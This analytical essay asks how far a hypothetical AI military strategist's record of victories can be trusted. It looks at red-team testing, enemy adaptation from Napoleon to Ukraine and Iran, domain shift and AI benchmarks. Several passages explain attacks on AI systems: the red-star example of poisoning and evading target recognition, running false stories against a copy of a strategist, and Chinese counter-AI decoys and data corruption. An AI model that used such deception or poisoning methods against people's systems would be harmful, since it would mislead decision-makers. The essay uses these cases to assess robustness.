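If 80% of future enemies have studied the records for six months and the rest have not prepared, adviser A would win about 52% of its contests (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) and adviser B about 96% (1 − 0.8 × 0.05), despite their identical records. The lower rows show how much the state would lose if somebody stole the software. Even adviser B would then be risky, so the leader would need to know how well its makers had protected the software.

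A hundred contests against one team measure how well that team's best plan works, but not whether another team would find a better one. For that question, each team counts as one observation, however many contests it plays. If three independent teams all fail to find a winning plan, the 95% upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed is still 63%. If nine teams all fail, it is 28%. Funding several teams for a moderate time is therefore better than running thousands of contests against one, provided each team has long enough to make a serious attempt.

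This kind of test has drawbacks. A successful team produces instructions for beating the state's own strategist that would be valuable to an enemy. The contests also take place in a simulator, so a team may win by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, or miss a plan that would work only in a real war.

If a team finds a winning plan, the makers will want to repair the weakness and test again. The next test needs both the old team, to check that its trick no longer works, and a new team, which may find a different trick, as KataGo's attackers did.

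## How enemies have adapted in real wars

Hired attackers can practise against the adviser as often as their budget allows, but a real enemy usually has to learn from its own defeats, captured equipment and other countries' wars. Even so, enemies have found ways to counter a celebrated commander and several guided weapons, and China's army now trains to counter AI. None of these cases involves an AI strategist, so they are better evidence of how enemies learn than of how an AI strategist would respond.

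### Napoleon and the Trachenberg Plan

By 1813 Napoleon had the kind of record that makes people defer to a strategist. He had defeated Austria, Russia and Prussia between 1805 and 1807, and Austria again in 1809. He lost most of his army in Russia in 1812, but he raised another and won two battles in Germany in May 1813.

During a truce that summer, the leaders of Russia, Prussia and Sweden met at Trachenberg, in Silesia, and agreed on a plan for fighting Napoleon, which Austria also adopted. They would field three main armies. If Napoleon himself advanced on one, it would retreat while the other two attacked his supply lines and the forces he had left under his marshals. One of the planners, Crown Prince Bernadotte of Sweden, had been one of those marshals in earlier campaigns and knew Napoleon's methods.

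| 1813 | Battle | French commander | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Grossbeeren | Oudinot | Allies |
| 26 August | Katzbach | Macdonald | Allies |
| 26–27 August | Dresden | Napoleon | French |
| 29–30 August | Kulm | Vandamme | Allies |
| 6 September | Dennewitz | Ney | Allies |
| 16–19 October | Leipzig | Napoleon | Allies |

The allies departed from their plan at Dresden. They attacked the city, stayed to fight after Napoleon arrived, and lost more than three times as many men as he did. But by October, his subordinates' defeats had cost him so many troops that the allied armies heavily outnumbered him when they converged on Leipzig. He retreated across the Rhine and abdicated the next April.

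In 1813, Napoleon won every major battle he commanded in person until Leipzig. The allies had arranged for most of the fighting to happen where he wasn't, though they had not found a way to beat him in an even fight. Anyone who counted only the battles he commanded would have seen no sign of trouble.

Napoleon could see what his enemies were doing but had no answer to it, because he could command in only one place at a time. He marched against the army in Silesia more than once, and each time its commander, Blücher, withdrew and left him with tired troops and no victory.

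An AI strategist might not have that limit, since it could direct every army at once. Its enemies would then have to look for forces on its side that it couldn't direct, such as units that have lost communications or allies that make their own decisions.

The plan was only one cause of Napoleon's defeat. He had lost his veterans and most of his cavalry horses in Russia, Austria had joined his enemies, and the Prussians had reformed their army after he crushed it in 1806. Nobody can rerun 1813 without the plan, so its separate effect is unknown. But the plan let the allies use their greater numbers without needing a general as good as Napoleon.

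The strategist Edward Luttwak argued in *Strategy* (1987) that success in war can provoke the response that ends it, because the longer a method keeps working, the more reason the enemy has to study it and change. He also concluded that a device of modest value may stay useful for longer than a brilliant one, because enemies work hardest to counter whatever hurts them most.

An enemy's response can even turn an advantage into a liability. In the Second World War, British night bombers carried a tail radar called Monica that warned of fighters behind them. German engineers built a receiver that let their fighters find the bombers by homing in on Monica's signal. The British removed Monica in 1944, after a German night fighter carrying the receiver landed in England by mistake.

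Luttwak's argument leaves open how soon the enemy will respond, and sometimes the response comes too late. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, before the French army could adjust to German methods. A leader who expects a short war could hope for the same. In the invented case, though, the country across the sea has had six campaigns to study before the war begins.

### Guided weapons in Ukraine

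Unlike Napoleon's campaigns, weapons give us repeated measurements of performance. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian military assessments, written between autumn 2023 and April 2024, of how well Western guided weapons were working. Many of these weapons use GPS to find their targets, and Russia jams GPS signals from the ground.

| Weapon | Early results | Later results | Limits of the evidence |
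|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | Over 50% hit in early 2023 | Under 10% within months | Few late shots, many of them unobserved |
| JDAM guided bomb | Surprised Russia in February 2023 | Fell within weeks, improved after a patch in May, fell to a low in July | Over 60% for much of the year, but no monthly figures |
| GBU-39 small bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hit | No reported fall | In use only since November 2023 |

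The Excalibur figure is less exact than it looks. If observers saw 12 late shots and one hit, the hit rate would be 8%, but a shell with a true rate of 34% would still score one hit or none about 5% of the time. A fall from over 50% would almost certainly be real, but its size would be uncertain. Crews gave up on the shell partly because of jamming and partly because it needed time-consuming calculations and programming. They had largely stopped using it before the United States stopped supplying it.

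The JDAM bomb shows both sides adapting. Within weeks of its arrival in Ukraine, Russian jamming was making some bombs miss by anywhere from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Ukraine reported the problem, and the United States and the manufacturers supplied guidance that resisted jamming better. Russia then added more countermeasures over the summer. Although the annual success rate was over 60%, a pilot flying in July could not have relied on it. An AI strategist's overall win rate could similarly hide a recent decline.

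The GBU-39 is the best evidence here that enemies don't quickly counter every weapon. It had been in use for about five months when the Ukrainian assessments ended, whereas the JDAM had problems within weeks. The assessments attribute the GBU-39's success to its small surface area, which makes it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. That success may not last, since Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

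Some weapons were harder to jam because they didn't depend on GPS alone. Britain's Storm Shadow missile has two other means of navigation, one of which matches the ground below to a stored map. Ukraine also asked for old M26 rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They are less accurate than guided rockets that aren't being jammed, but they have no guidance to jam. The adviser's makers could check whether the plans behind its 60 wins all depended on one source, such as the same satellite pictures. If they did, an enemy could spoil them all by attacking that source.

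These assessments may be biased. Ukraine wrote them partly to persuade its allies to improve the weapons, which gave it a reason to stress the failures. Its officials also disagreed about how serious the failures were. One called the rockets from HIMARS launchers completely ineffective by the second year, while Kyiv still considers them effective, even though jamming can push them 15 metres or more off target. Crews sometimes used drones to destroy the jammers before firing.

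### When nobody knows whether the enemy has adapted

Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles shows how hard it can be to identify an enemy's countermeasure. Ukraine relies mainly on the American Patriot system to shoot these missiles down. *Iskander* (2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines reports that Russia had modified its Iskander missile to get past Patriot.

| Period | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
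|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | 939 | 227 | 24% |
| Start of 2025 to early summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The main difficulty in comparing the periods is that Ukraine tended to intercept either most of the missiles in an attack or none of them. From June to September, it intercepted none in 36 of 50 attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in six attacks. The evidence from those months is therefore closer to 50 separate results (one per attack) than to 179 (one per missile), and one or two good nights could change the average considerably. The mix of missile types also differs slightly between periods, but this is a smaller problem.

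A missile that gets through also doesn't prove that Patriot failed, because Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries and many targets had no protection. RUSI did find that interception rates trended downward in places known to have a launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa, though even there the rates varied widely from month to month.

RUSI considers three explanations. Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path, so that they come down faster and can turn harder. A missile moving twice as fast could turn with four times the force. But Patriot's newest interceptor has hit test targets that move much faster than an Iskander. Russia may instead have improved the missile's decoys. That would fit reports of a software change, but there is no concrete evidence of it. The third explanation is that Russia overwhelmed the defences with large salvos. RUSI finds this unconvincing, because many Iskanders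 hit targets that no other missiles were attacking, and Ukraine seems to have done better against larger groups.

If the adviser lost three battles in a row, the leader's staff could easily have the same argument. The defeats might be due to an enemy counter, bad luck or a shortage of ships, and each cause would call for a different remedy.

### How long adaptation takes

The shortest estimates of how long enemies take to adapt come from the drone war in Ukraine. In an article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, David Axe reports that the analyst Samuel Bendett estimated the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, thought it typically took a few months but could take a few weeks.

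Axe describes one such cycle in late 2025. Most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras, so the Russians waited for fog and drove armoured vehicles through it, most notably at Pokrovsk in early November. Ukraine then fitted many more drones with thermal cameras, which can detect vehicles through fog. Russia's average gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. Many factors affect winter fighting, so the cameras may not explain the whole decline.

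Other responses took longer. The JDAM's makers took about three months to deliver their improvement, and Napoleon's enemies took more than seven years to get from Austerlitz to Trachenberg. Much of the difference probably comes from how often each side can experiment. A drone crew can try a new radio frequency and see within hours whether it worked, but a government can seldom test a plan for a whole war more than once.

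An AI strategist makes decisions on several of these timescales. An enemy might learn within weeks how the AI routes supply convoys but need years to learn how it chooses where to invade. The enemy can also learn from other countries. The Washington Post reported that a senior Ukrainian official was certain Russia was sharing with China what it learned about Western weapons. The official added that China was watching the war in any case.

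### Counter-AI training, decoys and false data

An enemy can also go after the information and software behind an AI system's decisions. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes how China's army, the People's Liberation Army, prepares for what it calls counter-AI warfare. It divides an opponent's AI into three targets:

- data, which troops can corrupt by feeding in false records or by using coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors
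- algorithms, which they can confuse by moving in unexpected ways or by supplying inputs that send the system on fruitless searches
- computing power, which they can destroy with strikes on data centres and links, or overload with electromagnetic noise.

In one exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force used AI-assisted targeting to look for the Red Force's artillery but fired at decoy guns and false signals instead. Blue appeared to have destroyed the artillery, but its fire had revealed the positions of its own guns, which hurt it more than the wasted shells did. The umpires ruled that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

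That exercise shows what Chinese units practise, but it is weak evidence of how the method would work in war, because the Chinese army controlled both sides. Chinese units also train in case their own systems are fooled. Their commanders take part in simulations that include bad advice from an AI, so that they learn when to overrule it.

Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from, and evasion means fooling a system that has already learned. The Modern War Institute at West Point illustrates the difference with an invented example. Suppose a country knows that foreign analysts are photographing its tanks to train a target-recognition system. In peacetime it paints a red star on every tank they are likely to see, and the system learns that enemy tanks have red stars. In wartime the country removes the stars, so the system misses its tanks. The country could also paint stars on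 civilian vehicles so that the system mistakes them for military ones. Evasion needs less preparation. If the system has learned to recognise tanks in desert colours, an enemy can repaint its tanks for woodland.

The enemy might find out what the system looks for by sending out different vehicles and noting which ones draw a response. This takes time, and the enemy may lose some vehicles. The defender can make its images harder to poison by checking where they come from and collecting them in varied conditions, though nobody can check millions of images by hand. An AI strategist that learned from past campaigns would have a similar weakness, because its enemies helped produce the data.

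People have fallen for false data too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German analysts about where the invasion would come. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) explains that US doctrine treats an enemy's sensors as a channel for reaching the enemy's decision-maker. The deception succeeds only if that person does something useful to the deceiver, so planners have to work out what evidence would lead to that action.

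An AI strategist's reactions could be easier to predict than a general's, which planners of a deception can only guess. If the planners had a copy of the strategist, or a commercial model much like it, they could test thousands of false stories on it and keep the one that most reliably produced the wrong recommendation. Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that leaves the enemy confused from deception that makes it confident of the wrong answer. The second kind would be more dangerous, because a leader might notice that an adviser was confused and wait. KataGo showed this kind of misplaced confidence when it put its chance of winning above 99% shortly before losing.

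Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has argued for years that AI may help deceivers more than the people trying to see through them. In War on the Rocks in 2019, he and Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app". *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name, describes the "fog-of-war machines" the book proposes, which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, says the US military should look for ways to use AI that exploit deception, large numbers, decentralised command and resistance to cyberattack.

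Some simple arithmetic helps explain why decoys can defeat a system that is good at recognising them. Let R be the number of real targets and D the number of decoys. If the system flags a share d of the real targets and wrongly flags a share f of the decoys, then

share of flagged objects that are real = dR / (dR + fD)

Suppose the enemy has 10 real missile launchers and 90 decoys, and the system flags 90% of the launchers and 10% of the decoys. It flags nine of each, so half its targets are real. If the enemy adds 900 decoys, the system flags nine launchers and 99 decoys, so only about 8% of its targets are real, even though it can tell a launcher from a decoy as well as before. To get back to half, its makers would have to cut the share of decoys it flags from 10% to about 0.9%.

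The calculation favours the deceiver only if convincing decoys are cheap. AI can also help the other side spot decoys by comparing radar, heat and camera images over many days. A launcher that no fuel truck ever visits would start to look suspicious. Nobody yet knows which side will gain more. This matters to a leader considering a first strike, because a surprise attack works only if the attacker knows where the important targets are. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with the fear that a country with superintelligent AI could disarm a nuclear rival. If Geist is right, enough of the rival's weapons could stay hidden to make the attempt too dangerous.

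### The 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces had little trouble finding targets. They used AI to help identify and rank targets, and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in just over a month. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Iran could not match American air power, so it concentrated on what that power depends on. *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (Reo, Magdy and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press report, reconstructs the campaign from satellite images and interviews with regional officials. Within two days, Iran had destroyed structures protecting US radars in Kuwait and Bahrain. It also hit portable radars in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The one in Jordan was reportedly destroyed. The US Army owned only 13 of that kind, and each costs about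 half a billion dollars.

Iran then turned to attacking aircraft and buildings. It made more than 50 successful strikes on 18 sites in the first month. By the end of August, more than 115 strikes by Iran and its allied militias had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites. Two regional officials told Reo and colleagues that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Persian Gulf.

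Scanlon (2026) reports in Defense News that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90% by late March, according to US Central Command. That same month, Iranian attacks damaged five refuelling aircraft and an E-3 Sentry, a plane that tracks other aircraft and directs air operations. The launch count alone would have made Iran look almost finished, but it was still hitting equipment that was hard to replace.

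Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told Scanlon that Iran seemed to have chosen its targets knowing how US air power works and where it is exposed. Joe Costa of the Atlantic Council gave a more modest reason, that stationary equipment on the ground is much easier to hit than aircraft in flight. Both could be right. Iran also hit the radars too early to have learned about them from the fighting, which suggests that it had prepared much of this before the war. It had already fought the United States and Israel in June 2025.

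Iran also responded by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that carries much of the Gulf's oil. On 9 November, President Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over". Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026) reported that commercial traffic through the strait was still about 65% below its prewar level. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found that the war had no decisive result as of 26 November, and that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that attempted the passage.

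Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were built to do. Besides proposing targets, the systems passed warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, whom The Washington Institute cites. Neither task required the software to judge whether hitting more targets would end the war.

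Human leaders in the US decided to attack Iran, set the aims and estimated how long the war would take. Spetalnick (2026) notes in *Trump's Iran dilemma* that Trump first spoke of weeks, but the war was in its sixth month by August. By July, the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

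Responsibility is harder to divide for the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the Air Force's pursuit of speed. In the opening weeks, leaders chose a pace of roughly 500 targets a day, which the software made possible. At that pace, people considering targets one at a time would have had less than three minutes for each. Large staffs can review many targets at once, so the real time may have been longer.

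The war is poor evidence that an AI strategist would have failed. Arquilla sees it as another failure of strategic bombing, and bombing campaigns disappointed their planners long before AI. Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, calls airpower both essential and insufficient. An AI strategist that considered the whole war might have foreseen the closure of the strait and advised against attacking. Central Command also says it achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region, so whether the war failed depends partly on which aims one counts.

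The war is much better evidence against treating 13,000 targets as a reason to trust AI with strategy. Iran moved the contest to shipping and fixed bases, where faster targeting helped the United States less. It didn't need to find a flaw in the software or get better at finding targets. The allies did something somewhat similar in 1813, when they moved the fighting away from Napoleon.

### Whether an AI strategist could adapt faster than its enemy

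An Excalibur shell could not change its own guidance when Russia started jamming it. People had to notice the misses, report them, and design and deliver a fix. An AI strategist might do most of this itself in hours. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from SCSP, a US think tank on technology and security, predicts that the fastest learner will win and that a force able to change its methods overnight will crush one that takes years to buy new equipment. If that is right, the weapons data could make an AI strategist look more fragile than it would be.

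A simple model shows how much speed could help. Suppose the enemy takes a days to find a counter, the strategist's side takes n days to notice and r days to repair the weakness, and the enemy then starts looking for another. The strategist is effective for this share of the time:

a / (a + n + r)

In an invented example, the enemy takes 60 days to find a counter to the strategist's approach, and the strategist takes 30 days to notice the counter and another 60 to repair the approach. The strategist is then effective 40% of the time. If AI cuts the repair to one day, the share rises to 66%, and if the strategist also notices within three days, it rises to 94%. But if the enemy uses AI to find each counter in 15 days, while the strategist still takes 30 days to notice and one to repair, the share falls to 33%.

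Noticing that an enemy has adapted may be the hardest part to speed up, because it depends on evidence from the war. A strategist directing thousands of drone flights a day would soon see its losses rise, but one planning a major operation every few months would have very little evidence, and faster computing wouldn't produce more operations. Even with data on hundreds of missiles, RUSI could not say why interceptions had declined. A strategist that reacted to every setback would make mistakes of its own, and an enemy could stage setbacks to mislead it.

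In the model, every day of weakness also does the same amount of harm. Ukraine could survive a month in which JDAMs performed badly and use them again the next. But if the enemy's first successful counter sinks the fleet, the adviser's ability to fix the weakness by morning makes little difference.

A strategist can also recommend not fighting. In the summer of 1813, Austria offered to mediate between Napoleon and his enemies before it joined them, and he rejected the terms. He had good reason to trust his skill in battle, and he went on to win at Dresden. The adviser's 60 wins all come from contests that somebody had already decided to fight, so they are no evidence that it would recognise when to settle.

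## Why skill can fail in new theatres and with new technologies

The adviser has never planned a war at sea. It could do badly there even if no foreign analyst had ever studied its campaigns, because what it learned on land may be incomplete or wrong at sea. The size of this risk depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

Skill can fail when familiar situations come up more or less often than before. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft had great success against Iraq with laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light on the target. Cloud blocks that light, and it interfered with some of the attacks. Over Kosovo in 1999, cloud covered more than half the sky for most of the 78-day campaign, and NATO called off many attacks even though its crews and bombs were no worse than before.

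Suppose the adviser wins 99% of its battles in open country and 70% in cities, and only 5% of its past battles were in cities. It wins 97.6% overall and has about a 23% chance of winning 60 in a row. In a war where 80% of the battles are in cities, the same adviser wins 76%. A leader with separate results for each terrain could predict the drop, but a record of 60 battles would include only about three in cities, which is too few to show the weakness.

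A familiar sign can also be followed by a different outcome. Napoleon took Vienna in 1805 and again in 1809, and Austria made peace within months each time. In September 1812 he took Moscow and waited there about five weeks for the Tsar to negotiate, but the Tsar never did. More victories like those in Austria would not have helped, because each one strengthened his expectation that taking a capital would bring peace. Similarly, an adviser that has learned from fighting militias that silence means defeat could misread a navy that goes silent because it is about to attack.

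Other wars involve weapons or actions that past experience doesn't include. At Hampton Roads in March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships whose shot mostly bounced off its armour. Decades of fighting between wooden ships had not prepared the Union officers for this. An AI adviser may also lack experience with its own side's weapons. If its simulator has no undersea drones, it may never suggest using them.

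### A limit on how much worse a system can do

Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved a limit on a system's error in new conditions. The theorem covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an attack will succeed. Let h be the rule that the system has learned, and H the set of all rules it could have learned. Then

error of h in new conditions ≤ error of h in old conditions + D + λ

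- The old error is the share of cases that h gets wrong in the old conditions.
- D measures how far the conditions differ. For any two rules in H, compare how often they disagree with each other in the old conditions and in the new ones. D is the largest difference for any pair. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)
- λ is the error of the best single rule for both sets of conditions. It is the lowest total that any one rule in H can achieve when its old error and its new error are added together.

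Suppose one rule predicts that an attack will succeed whenever the attacker outnumbers the defender three to one, and a second rule also requires that the attacker can resupply within a week. The two rules disagreed in only 1% of cases on the border, because a road always led to the front. They disagree in 41% of cases across the sea, so D is at least 0.4. If D is exactly 0.4, the adviser's error on the border was 2%, and λ is 0.05, then the adviser could be wrong up to 47% of the time across the sea, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

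That is an upper limit, and the adviser may do much better. But its 60 wins help only with the first term. D depends on the new conditions, so nobody can calculate it from old results. The staff could estimate D without fighting, because it depends on what situations look like, not on how they turn out. They could collect charts, weather reports and shipping data from the strait, then check how often rules that agreed on the border now disagree.

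λ is harder to estimate, because it depends on which predictions would prove right in the new war. It is large when familiar signs have new consequences. No rule that looks only at whether the capital has fallen can be right about both Austria and Russia. Hidden weapons have the same effect. If the adviser's data cannot distinguish a fleet with submarines from one without them, every rule it could learn will treat the two alike.

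The adviser's choices during a campaign also affect which situations it faces next, so an early mistake could lead to situations even less like those it was trained on.

### Systems with the same record can behave differently

The adviser might have learned either of the two rules about attacks, since both fit nearly everything that happened on the border. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many systems that do about equally well on test cases similar to the training cases. The makers cannot tell these systems apart by their scores, and which one they get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training.

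D'Amour and colleagues tested systems that recognise images, read medical scans, process language and make predictions from health records. They varied only details that left ordinary test scores unchanged, then ran stress tests designed to probe particular behaviour. In every application, systems with equivalent ordinary scores performed differently on the stress tests.

Underspecified training is a separate problem from misleading training data. In the paper's example of misleading data, a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. Using the ink improved the program's score. When training is underspecified, a sound rule would score just as well as a shortcut, but the developers may still end up with a program that uses the shortcut.

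The makers could train the adviser ten times, changing only the starting numbers, and ask all ten versions to plan the same war at sea. Widely different plans would show the leader that success on the border does not determine how such a system behaves at sea. The makers could also change one detail at a time to check that the plan changes when the enemy's fuel depot is moved but not when it is renamed.

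The systems in these experiments date from 2020, and each did one narrow task. Today's large models learn from far more varied material, which probably rules out more of the bad shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues also found signs that developers can require sounder behaviour without lowering scores on ordinary tests. The adviser's makers might therefore prepare it for the sea without making it worse on land.

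### How well AI handles unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests how well an AI copes with something new. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model worked out each game's mechanics as logical rules and used those rules to plan.

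The test has two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, a "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results, shown here with the September ones for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
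| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These results make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what was in its training data. They also show how much a score can depend on the software around a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

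The adviser's record likewise reflects the whole system, including its memory and data links. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. If the adviser's memory is on a server it cannot reach at sea, it may be much less capable there than it was when it won on the border.

ARC's games are also easier for a newcomer than war is. The player can try an action and see the result at once, and the designers have checked that people can solve every game. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, called GPT-6 Astra impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust its new ability was. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expects such models to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

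### Planning software and unfamiliar military problems

The US Air Force's DASH planning experiments are closer to the adviser's work. The best software easily outperformed people in the September 2025 round. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a drifting Navy vessel. The operators had an hour, and one of them was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

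The problems were also new to the software. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which covered the commander's intent and the chances that particular missiles and jammers would defeat a given target. People often forgot or misremembered these details under pressure, while the best software retained them all.

This is good evidence that software can beat people on an unfamiliar problem when somebody has written down the relevant facts. But in a war with new technology, people may not know the chance that a missile will defeat its target. The experiment also covered only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for developing an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

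The U.S. Department of War reported that in an earlier round, the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw caused at least two thirds of the invalid ones. People on a staff would probably make more varied mistakes and might catch some of each other's. The software's errors were also subtle. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), this makes them harder to catch, and correcting them takes more expertise.

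The Air Force has since tried moving people between domains. In a 2026 round, a Space Force service member led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Major Erik Murdock of the Space Force as saying, "while our domains are different, our decision-making challenges are identical." If that were true of land and sea, much of the adviser's skill would carry over. But the supporting data measured workload. They suggest that both services have to combine a lot of information quickly, which doesn't mean that a good decision in one domain would be good in the other.

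### A language model plays Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, play Russia in an imagined Arctic crisis against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform anchored under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The model had to make one national decision each turn, guided by a prompt that weighted Russia's priorities and institutions and penalised escalation.

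When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor, and ordered undersea operations that Russia could deny. The response divided the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

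The model was weaker on details. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Poland doesn't buy from Russia. Its operations always ran smoothly, without the delays and corruption that hamper real Russian operations. Some moves, such as proposing a UN conference on the Arctic environment, had no clear purpose. The pressure also sometimes seemed to continue whatever NATO did.

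Experts on Russia also found the model too measured. It made no nuclear threats and never reacted out of proportion. Wolfe partly attributes this to the prompt, which rewarded caution and did not describe President Putin's temperament.

The game tested whether a model could imitate Russia, which is a different skill from choosing the best strategy. It had no score, so the institute had to rely on the opinions of the attachés and four outside experts, who sometimes raised widely different concerns. A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but the institute still could not be sure whether Russia would have acted as the model did.

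### The case against AI command

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023) that more data and computing power will not make machine learning fit for command. They describe machine learning as inductive because it extends patterns found in past cases. Command, they argue, needs abduction, which is reasoning from incomplete and ambiguous clues to the best explanation of events. If an enemy fleet leaves port at an unusual hour, a commander has to consider explanations that may appear in no earlier war. If Hunter and Bowen are right, even a much longer record of victories would not qualify the adviser to command.

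Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue more narrowly in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes prediction easier, but that decisions also require data and judgement, by which they mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable. AI should therefore do well at tasks with plentiful data and clear aims, such as some logistics, and much less well at strategy, where data are poor and people disagree about the aims. An AI adviser might correctly predict that an attack has a 70% chance of sinking the enemy fleet and a 20% chance of drawing in a third country, but the leader would still have to decide whether sinking the fleet was worth the risk of a wider war.

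Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence against Hunter and Bowen's argument. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, then produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, and OpenAI's AI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training data. Finding a proof also involves guessing which unfamiliar idea might explain the known facts and dropping it if it fails, which is at least close to abduction.

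The reply is weaker against Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because the mathematicians had a clear aim and didn't have to weigh it against human lives. Success on one kind of new problem also doesn't guarantee success on another. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a famous open problem, but it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games until OpenAI changed two settings.

### When nobody can check the answer

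A mathematician, or a proof-checking program, can go through a proof line by line. A system can therefore make thousands of bad attempts, as long as one of them works. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right. With 5,000 attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%

Without any checker, the system would have to pick an attempt at random, and its chance would still be 0.1%.

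The adviser's nearest equivalent to a checker is its simulator, which sometimes passes bad plans. Suppose that about five in every 5,000 plans are good, and that the simulator passes all the good plans and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 5,000 plans, about five good ones and 50 bad ones would pass, so only 9% of the passing plans would be good. Generating 50,000 plans would produce ten times as many passing plans, but the share of good ones would still be 9%. Until somebody improves the simulator, extra computing power does little to help a leader choose a good plan.

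Some parts of a plan are much easier to check than others. Staff can calculate whether their ships have enough fuel, but not whether sinking the enemy's ships would make its government settle. When the Air Force tested plans for viability, it measured something similar to whether the ships had enough fuel.

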